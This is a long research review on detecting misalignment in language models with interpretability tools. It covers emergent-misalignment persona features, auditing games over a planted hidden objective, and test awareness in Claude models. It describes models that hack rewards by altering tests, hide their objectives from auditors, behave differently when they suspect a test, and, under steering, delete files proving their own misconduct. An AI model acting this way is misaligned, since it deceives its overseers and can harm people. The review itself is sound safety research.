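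Wang and colleagues propose that training on bad car advice strengthens a feature for villains because the base model learned many characters from its training text, some of whom would plausibly give bad advice. Making such a character more active raises the probability of the bad answers, which fine-tuning rewards, but also brings out the character's other habits. They tested part of this by steering the original model with feature #10 and measuring how well it predicted the answers in each dataset. Prediction improved on all the datasets of incorrect answers and got worse on almost all the datasets of correct ones. Strengthening the feature is therefore one way for training to reduce its loss, though this does not show that training has to work that way.

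Some evidence also came from the written reasoning of o3-mini. After the researchers trained the model by rewarding it for wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes referred to playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

### A rise before behaviour tests showed a problem

The change in feature #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of fine-tuned models. To test whether it could give an early warning, Wang and colleagues made mixes of 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect ones.

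| Training data | Share of bad data at which feature #10 had clearly risen | Share at which misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |
| Code | 5% | 75% |

Feature #10 had already risen at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the feature rose at a smaller share of bad data than misalignment did, but not necessarily earlier in a model's training. The result supports using the feature to flag suspicious datasets. It doesn't show that a model with a raised feature #10 will go on to misbehave, and the models trained on 5% bad data apparently did not on these tests.

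A further experiment suggests that feature #10 can signal undesirable behaviour that the main test misses. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests that check the code. The model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, yet feature #10 was more active in it than in a comparison model. On other tests, the model was more likely to pretend to have used tools it lacked and to remove safety checks.

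Feature #10 was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written answers, even though these models sometimes gave misaligned responses, mostly when they were also becoming incoherent. Wang and colleagues think this misalignment is a different phenomenon. They may be right, but a monitor built on feature #10 alone would still miss it.

All of this depended on knowing the bad behaviour in advance, because the 44 prompts had been designed to elicit it. When the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the top 100 labels would have come across all four, but would still have had to work out which features mattered and what behaviour to test for.

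### Undoing the damage with 120 examples

Reversing emergent misalignment took very little data. Fine-tuning the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code brought its misalignment score to practically zero. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the original training was unrelated to health.

The repair was less complete than the main score suggests. That score returned to its original level after about 30 training steps, but Wang and colleagues also tracked a wider set of bad behaviours, and some of these had not recovered after 180. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its original level. Health advice seems to have mainly suppressed the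 spread of misalignment to other subjects, leaving more of the learned tendency to write insecure code.

### Tracing bad answers within one model

Model diffing needs two closely related models, and the features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (December 2025) described a way to select features from a single model. They took a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer to the same prompt. They then estimated which features had made the misaligned answer more likely.

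The method extends the attribution that Templeton and colleagues had used for single tokens. Let $L$ be the loss on a whole answer, which is high when the model considers the answer improbable. The attribution of feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over many prompts and $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation $x_t$. The result estimates how much the loss would rise if researchers reset the activation to its average along the feature's direction $d_i$, instead of switching the feature off. If the estimate is 0.6 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the aligned one, the difference is 0.5. Averaging such differences over tokens and pairs removes most of what the two kinds of answer have in common.

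For simplicity, the formula projects the whole activation onto the direction and ignores the SAE's encoder, so it can assign a score to a feature that is inactive in the SAE. This is one reason the authors checked their candidates by steering.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two sets of 100 features, those with the highest attribution differences and those whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The attribution set contained more features that could steer towards or away from misalignment, and the average effect across the set was larger. They found the same result for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

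Unexpectedly, the same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it produces violent, inflammatory language, so the authors call it the "provocative" feature. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement with users by 40%, the largest effect of any candidate in each case. One feature can therefore produce two behaviours that look unrelated, and an auditor who found it active could not tell from that alone which to expect.

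### The helpful assistant feature

The original search covered only features that had become more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, another follow-up from December 2025, looks at the 1,000 features whose activity fell the most. Many of the most useful ones concern giving advice, explaining things or answering questions.

The feature with the largest fall, #-1, was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Strengthening it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. All the other features that reduced misalignment made the models less coherent. On web text, #-1 activates on instructional material, and in conversations it activates most strongly on the marker that opens each assistant reply. OpenAI therefore interprets it as representing the assistant's usual persona.

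Many of these features could suppress misalignment, but weakening them in the original GPT-4o caused little of it. The toxic persona and related features could both suppress and cause misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the features that rose as drivers of misalignment and those that fell as protective. The same fine-tuning changed both groups, so an account that mentions only the toxic persona leaves out part of what the training did.

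### Open-weight models and the origin of the features

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four models with public weights. They compared models fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same area, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. The models trained on harmful advice had misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. The researchers chose candidate features by their labels from those that had shifted most, then steered the models with these under the same 10% limit on incoherence.

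| Model | Candidates tested | Candidates that induced misalignment | Strongest feature | Highest misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

The strongest Gemma 3 feature closely resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. The other labels show that misalignment can take several forms. Random features from the same lists almost never had an effect. In the three models for which Vetter and colleagues give figures, random features averaged at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. The labels were therefore somewhat useful, although four out of five candidates still failed. How much a feature had shifted in training did not predict how well it steered.

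Vetter and colleagues also asked where the features came from. The models' training texts are secret, so they instead took a million web documents from a public collection and ranked them by the average activity of each of 23 features. The top documents often described fictional villains, domination or abuse. For sarcasm features, they were mocking texts on many subjects. This correlation shows what kind of document activates a feature now, but the model may have learned the feature from a different kind.

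Fine-tuning models on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases but did not make the models reliably misaligned. Recasting selected documents as answers to user questions did not produce reliable misalignment either. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time. However, training Gemma 3 on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration raised its misalignment rate to 10.4%, with incoherence just under 10%. Question-and-answer pairs inspired by random documents produced a misalignment rate of only 4.0%.

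The villainous content therefore contributed to misalignment, but only in a suitable form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the assistant role, which a web page about a villain does not do. They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or some other property of AI-written text was responsible. The experiment also shows that a feature can become more active without the model showing the behaviour linked to it.

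### Is the feature the cause?

Steering establishes that the toxic persona feature can produce misalignment and that subtracting it can reduce misalignment. It does not establish that the feature made the fine-tuned models misaligned, because an intervention can stop a behaviour without reversing whatever started it. The same reasoning would also implicate the sarcasm features, the provocative feature and the loss of the assistant persona. In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%, but a lack of polite hedging is unlikely to be what made that model misaligned.

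The features' effects also overlap. Wang and colleagues found that the directions of their ten features were more similar to one another than those of random features, so adding one partly adds the others. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of a fine-tuned model. For example, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate, whereas a satire feature did.

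*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* disputes the persona explanation, arguing that the training damages a model's ability to represent characters rather than making it adopt a toxic one. In its experiments, models trained on insecure code gave ratings that bunched near the top of the scale, quite unlike those of ordinary models told to play toxic characters. This evidence is only behavioural and does not explain why persona features steer so well, but it is a reason not to treat the persona label as a complete description.

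A better test of causation is whether the feature is necessary for the behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that removing a persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced misalignment from about 21% to 10%, while removing random directions left it near 22%. The direction is therefore a partial cause of the misalignment in that model, and about half of the misalignment remains unexplained.

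Removal during training can have a larger effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used contrast directions instead of an SAE on one Qwen model of 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave the model identical answers with two different introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences between the model's activations gave a small set of directions. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have behaved well elsewhere only because the fine-tuning had not worked.

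Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, largely avoided that problem. They selected 20 SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning with an added penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_i - f_i^{\,0}\big)^2 + \sum_{i \in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_i^{\,0} - f_i\big)^2\Big]$$

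Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the model being trained, and $f_i^{\,0}$ is its strength in an unchanged copy given the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, is zero unless one of these features moves in the harmful direction.

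When the features were chosen using only bad financial advice, penalizing them reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on, but their success at this fell by about 4%, and incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random features did not have this effect. So in a single pass through the data, the spread of misalignment to other subjects depended heavily on these 20 features.

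With more passes through the data, the misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later, unpenalized layers, so it did not depend on those layers learning to work around the penalty. Replacing the activations at the penalized layer with those of the original model removed the misalignment, which showed that the change responsible was already present at that layer. Training had first produced misalignment through the 20 penalized features, and when these were blocked, longer training produced it through others. A new search at the same layer found other features that could steer the behaviour, and penalizing these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

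## Finding a hidden objective planted in a model

OpenAI's researchers knew how their models misbehaved before they began looking for features. An auditor usually doesn't know this, and a model with a hidden objective may give false answers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) summarises a study of this situation by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. Researchers at Anthropic secretly trained a model to pursue a particular objective and challenged other teams to discover it.

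### Planting the objective

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot learns to give answers that a second network, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model has learned to imitate human ratings and can make mistakes, which the chatbot may learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. In one, reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette recipe.

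The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these biases as real. A language model wrote the documents to look like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts. In a comment on the forum version of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks explains that this step alone did not make Haiku exploit the biases. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it also began to exploit the other five. It even exploited new biases that it learned about only during testing. The only link between these behaviours was the idea that reward models score them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model's objective was to get high scores.

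The model readily admitted this at first, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal the reason for its behaviour. They did this partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### What the four teams found

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned about one of the 52 behaviours. It then had to explain the cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the only team without the training data failed. *Methodology and findings on detecting hidden misalignment in AI models*, a set of anonymous reading notes on the study, describes in more detail what each team could use.

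| Team | Model weights | Training data | SAE | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No | No |

The best-performing team used an SAE and found the documents about reward models after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. Anthropic's summary gives no other durations.

If the notes are right about Team 3, auditors could solve the game without an SAE. The game can't show which missing resource caused Team 4 to fail, because it lacked all three. Anthropic considers the training data crucial, since finding the documents was the breakthrough for every successful team. From there, a team could read the list of biases or ask the model about them. Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams.

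Questioning the model produced some clues. It rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10. When auditors began its answer for it with the opening of a fake private scratchpad, it sometimes went on to write that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

### From a recipe to a training document

The researchers also studied auditing methods after the game, when the objective was no longer a secret. One of their examples shows how an auditor could use an SAE to trace a strange output to its source:

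1. The auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and asks the model why it is there. The model gives a harmless reason, such as depth of flavour.
2. The auditor lists the features that are active while the model writes the recipe. Many concern cooking, but a few have nothing to do with food.
3. The auditor looks up the training texts on which these unexpected features are strongest, and finds documents about the biases of reward models.
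4. The documents describe other biases, which the auditor can use to predict how else the model will misbehave.
5. The auditor switches the features off and on while the model writes the recipe. Anthropic found that the features were causally responsible for the chocolate.

The best-performing team in the game used a shorter method: it gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until it found one for reward-model biases. The researchers were astonished at first because the team seemed to have extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

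They then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by their similarity in meaning to a query and does not use the audited model's activations. With the team's prompt as the query, it found the documents equally well. Both the prompt and the documents discuss unintended behaviour in AI systems, so matching them does not require any hidden knowledge. A search of the training data could therefore have provided most of what the SAE contributed to the team's central discovery.

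The omelette example is better evidence for the SAE. A semantic search for the recipe returned only other recipes, because the recipe's text has nothing in common with a document about reward models. The features active on the recipe linked it to such documents, and switching them off and on tested whether the link was causal. However, the researchers already knew which kind of feature to look for among all the active ones. Anthropic concludes that the study does not establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

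AI agents have since played the same game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved it in 13% of attempts. Individual agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may be higher than on an unfamiliar model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues tested agents on an adapted version of the game. Using a method that describes activations in sentences, the agents succeeded without the training data.

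### The open replication

Outside researchers could not examine the modified Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and released the resulting model (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used pairs of better and worse answers, instead of reinforcement learning, to teach it to exploit the biases and then to hide that it was doing so.

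This model's biases were harder to elicit than the original's. One method of questioning has the model write the user's side of a conversation, and another has it continue a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour. These methods revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model, respectively. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the training in concealment.

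Sheshadri and colleagues then studied the model's features with a public SAE for the ordinary Llama model. Anthropic's SAE had an advantage because its training text, unlike the public SAE's, included the documents about the biases. Even so, one of the 20 public SAE features they examined fired when the model exploited several unrelated biases, by adding a country's population in brackets, using unnecessary decimals, recommending films or encouraging the user to vote. It also fired on the documents that described the biases.

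An auditor could easily have dismissed this feature. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to chemistry terms and other technical text, and only partly to text about machine learning. A label based on that text would reveal little about what the feature did in the retrained model. Sheshadri and colleagues recognised its importance because they knew the biases. They did not run an auditing game, so they could not say whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not know them.

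### Features of concealing and confessing answers

The last stage of the replication's training used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one concealing the objective and one confessing it. James Hoffend, an independent researcher, ran 3,573 of these pairs through the model and compared the strengths of 65,536 features between the two answers in each pair. *When are concealment features learned* reports that 43 features were reliably stronger on the concealing answers, after correcting for testing so many at once. Hoffend then followed a few of them through the stages of training. The table gives the average strength on concealing answers minus the average on confessing ones.

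| Feature | After the documents | After training to exploit biases | After training to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflecting with praise or validation | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Stock self-description by an AI | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Feature 33404 (no clear label) | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |

Hoffend interprets the first two rows as evidence that the model learned to deflect questions only in the last stage. If so, a detector built on an earlier version of a model could fail on a later one. The difference for feature 33404, for example, fell by more than 90% between the first two stages. But Hoffend had earlier found that the original Llama already had a difference of 0.0200 on the praise feature, about half the final value. The later training may have suppressed and then restored part of an existing pattern.

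It is also doubtful that these features represent concealment. An answer that avoids a question contains more polite filler than one that admits to gaming a reward model, so a feature for polite filler would separate the two even if the model had no secret. The comparison also used the same answers that had trained the model to conceal, so it does not show that the features would work on new conversations. When Hoffend used the whole conversation instead of the answer alone, the effect disappeared.

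The method had other weaknesses. Hoffend averaged the activations over each answer before applying the SAE, which is designed for single tokens. He also used a statistical test that assumes independent samples, although the answers came in pairs. Nobody removed the features to see whether the model's answers would then reveal the hidden objective.

A second experiment tested whether the model treated reward models differently from other judges. Hoffend told it that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred a certain style, such as bullet points, and collected 2,250 answers. The answers matched the stated preference 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of the time, respectively. These similar rates are only weak evidence that the model follows any stated preference, because the scoring was crude. For example, an answer counted as mentioning a historical figure if it contained the digits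 "18". There was also no condition without a stated preference, so many of the answers might have matched anyway.

### Feature tools against questioning

Results from a single model are weak evidence of which auditing tools work in general. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared tools on three kinds of secret. One model had a secret word, another followed a secret rule, and a third had information about the user's gender but refused to state it. According to the summary in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), among methods that use only activations, SAEs were best for the user's gender, and a method based on the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation into a prediction of the next token, was best for the other two secrets. Among methods that only question the model, the most effective for all three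 was to have it complete a user's message beginning "The secret is".

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They also trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stricter one that explicitly penalised confessions.

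The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set-up, which makes 896 audits per set-up. The researchers later found an error in the training data for the stricter method, corrected it and repeated the experiments. These are some of the corrected results:

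| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only by prompting the model, and they succeeded because a second language model wrote varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chatting with the model. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

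The SAE did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. When the agent audited the version that was trained on documents and had the milder concealment training, it found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The list of active features included AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy. Two of the questioning tools each found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of the same model.

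Finding a relevant feature did not always lead the agent to the undesirable behaviour. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

AuditBench tested only a limited use of SAEs. The agent received a filtered list of features from 50 fixed, generic prompts. It could not request the features active on an answer that looked suspicious and had no access to training data, so it could not follow the steps that led from the omelette to the documents. AuditBench is therefore weak evidence against using an SAE that way, but stronger evidence that a list of labelled features, by itself, adds little to good questioning.

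### Planted objectives and natural ones

Researchers plant objectives so that they can check an auditor's answer. If an objective arose during ordinary training, nobody would know for certain whether the auditor had found the right explanation. But planting an objective may leave clues. A reader of the forum post doubted that the methods would work if a model had acquired its objective through reinforcement learning. Marks agreed that training on documents that state the objective was plausibly important for all of the auditing methods. Even with an empty prompt, 2.4% of the outputs from Anthropic's model contained information about the biases, which Marks attributes to how the researchers trained it.

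AuditBench supports this concern. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before any training in concealment, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. Audit success also depended on the training, averaging 51.3% across all tools for models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but 22.2% for those trained on conversations with the stricter kind. On the latter, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that use activations beat chat by 6.7 points in the easiest group but did worse than chat in both groups with the stricter training.

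Even the hardest of these models may be easier to audit than one whose objective arose naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a natural objective might be more diffuse. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that researchers can expect similar representations only if they create the test model in roughly the way the real problem would arise. A tool's success on a planted objective is therefore weak evidence that it would find a natural one. Failure is more informative, provided researchers used the tool well, because the planted case is probably easier.

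Success rates on planted objectives also don't measure false alarms. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, but a list of thousands of active features will almost always contain a few that look suspicious.

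## Detecting a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested

An audit can also go wrong if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. Its behaviour in the test may then fail to predict how it will treat real users. For example, a model that refuses to falsify accounts because the scenario looks staged might still falsify real ones.

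Models sometimes state their suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 report on pre-release tests, describes a conversation in which Sonnet 4.5 told a simulated user, "I think you're testing me". About 13% of the conversations produced by Anthropic's automated auditor contained remarks or refusals of this kind. In scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute, Sonnet 4.5 commented on being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4.5 did only about as well as its predecessors when the institute asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, so it had apparently become more inclined to mention tests without becoming better at recognising them.

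Testers can discard the conversations in which a model says it suspects a test and score the rest, but this works only if the model always states its suspicion. Finding an unspoken suspicion requires evidence from the model's activations. Researchers often call the suspicion a belief, but they can measure only an internal state that differs between tests and real use, and how behaviour changes when they alter that state.

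A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of respecting warnings and in roughly comparable real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The model succeeded in 61.3% of attempts in which it correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in 22.8% of those in which it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes a Google DeepMind team whose Gemini model took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle. A test score can therefore be too high or too low, and knowing that a model suspected a test is not enough to tell which.

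### The features that grew in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a partly trained version of Sonnet 4.5. They then used model diffing to compare an early version with the final one on several sets of prompts. Some sets consisted of honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. On these, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most. The researchers concentrated on four:

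| Feature | Text it responds to, or words it makes more likely |
|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | False statements and invented terms; "fake", "fraud", "suspicious" |
| Fictional content and entities | "fictional" |
| Machine-generated text | Boilerplate and nonsense; "lorem", from the standard placeholder text |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Discussions of AI safety and websites such as LessWrong |

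All four features fired on many tokens of a scenario designed to tempt the model into blackmail. For one set of honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the increase there could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about a test. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents. However, the lists of fastest-growing features also included ones for word fragments, colons in data files and sexual role play, so people had to decide which increases were related to tests.

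Another method, logit diff amplification, gave some support without using features. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models' logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{amplified}} = \ell_{\mathrm{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{new}} - \ell_{\mathrm{old}})$$

If a token scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, amplifying the difference with $\alpha = 1$ gives it a score of 4. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about tests more common and often earlier. In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 did not mention a test but the amplified version did, which suggests that the tendency was present in Sonnet 4.5's scores even when it did not show in its text.

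### What happened when researchers suppressed them

To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE features, including the four above and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were contrast directions from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" paired with "The following is a real scenario".

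| Test | Unsteered responses mentioning a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model talk less about testing, but only some of these suppressions led to misaligned actions. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and led to no misaligned actions.

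The highest rates were still lower than Sonnet 4's, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage prompts. So awareness may account for part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, but probably not all of it. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4.

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could delete files that proved its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction representing testing as opposed to ordinary conversation, it deleted the files. In longer audits, suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature led the model to keep a mine at full production while the runoff poisoned nearby villages. In most failures, as in this one, the model went along with harmful instructions or a leading scenario. Anthropic saw no sign that the model was concealing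 its own goals, and suggests that recognising a test may remind it of its ethical principles.

### Did suppression change only the belief?

Steering could have made the model behave worse in ways unrelated to testing. The comparison with random features is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that any steering of the same strength causes misbehaviour. The researchers also excluded garbled outputs. But the model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual for it, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

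A direction may also combine several concepts. For example, a vector might be the average of a direction for recognising tests and one for ethical behaviour. Subtracting it would weaken both, so misbehaviour could rise even if the model's belief about testing had no effect on how it behaved. Anthropic considers this unlikely because its contrast prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the features are not about ethics.

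That reply is weaker for "Fake or suspicious content", which had some of the largest effects in the long audits. A model that is less alert to fraud might also comply with more harmful requests from real users. Comparison with random features cannot rule this out, because most of them have nothing to do with suspicion. A change in misbehaviour also doesn't identify the concept behind it, since directions for emotions such as desperation can affect how Sonnet 4.5 behaves too.

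The financial crimes test is modest evidence for Anthropic's interpretation. Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned testing there, and suppressing the directions produced no misbehaviour. A direction that directly weakened ethical behaviour might have produced some, unless the model was already far from misbehaving in these scenarios. Suppressing the same directions in genuine conversations would be a more informative control. If the model complied with more harmful requests there too, the reason could not be that it had stopped believing it was being tested.

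The researchers also sampled ten responses from the earlier version of the model, without steering, to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among responses that did not mention a test, the strengths of the four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. If unspoken awareness causes most of the variation in the model's behaviour, these features capture little of that awareness.

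### How a natural language autoencoder works

Model diffing found features for fakery and fiction, and people then had to connect them with testing. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, instead describes an activation in sentences. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The activation verbalizer (AV) turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt containing a placeholder token, whose usual vector the researchers replace with the activation. It then writes a few short passages, at most about 500 tokens in total.
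2. The activation reconstructor (AR) turns the text back into an activation. It has only the layers up to the one that produced the original. It reads the description without seeing the activation, and a final learned step converts its own activation on the last token into a guess.

Training tries to minimise the rebuilding error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\Big[\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\,\Big]$$

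Here $h$ is an activation, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is a description that the AV writes for it. The AR learns in the ordinary way, by small adjustments that bring its reconstruction closer to $h$. The AV needs reinforcement learning because words can't be adjusted by small amounts. It writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that let the AR reconstruct the activation more accurately. If two descriptions lead to errors of 0.2 and 0.5, training makes the AV more likely to write descriptions like the first.

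A description can achieve a low loss without being true or even readable. In early experiments, some AVs began producing garbled text from which the AR could still rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both models on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and lists what a language model would need to consider at that point. The AV learns to produce this list from the activation at the end of the passage, and the AR learns to rebuild the activation from the list. Later in training, a penalty discourages the AV from moving too far from its starting point.

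After training on the summaries, the NLAs explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. To check whether the AV's wording contained a hidden code, the researchers tried paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Each change made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate, so most of the useful information was apparently in the ordinary meaning of the text.

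They also tested whether the descriptions captured something that affected behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions at one token, ran the original and edited texts through the AR, and steered Opus with the difference between the two outputs. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even numbers.

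### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and the response that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined did not mention a test. But one NLA description read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

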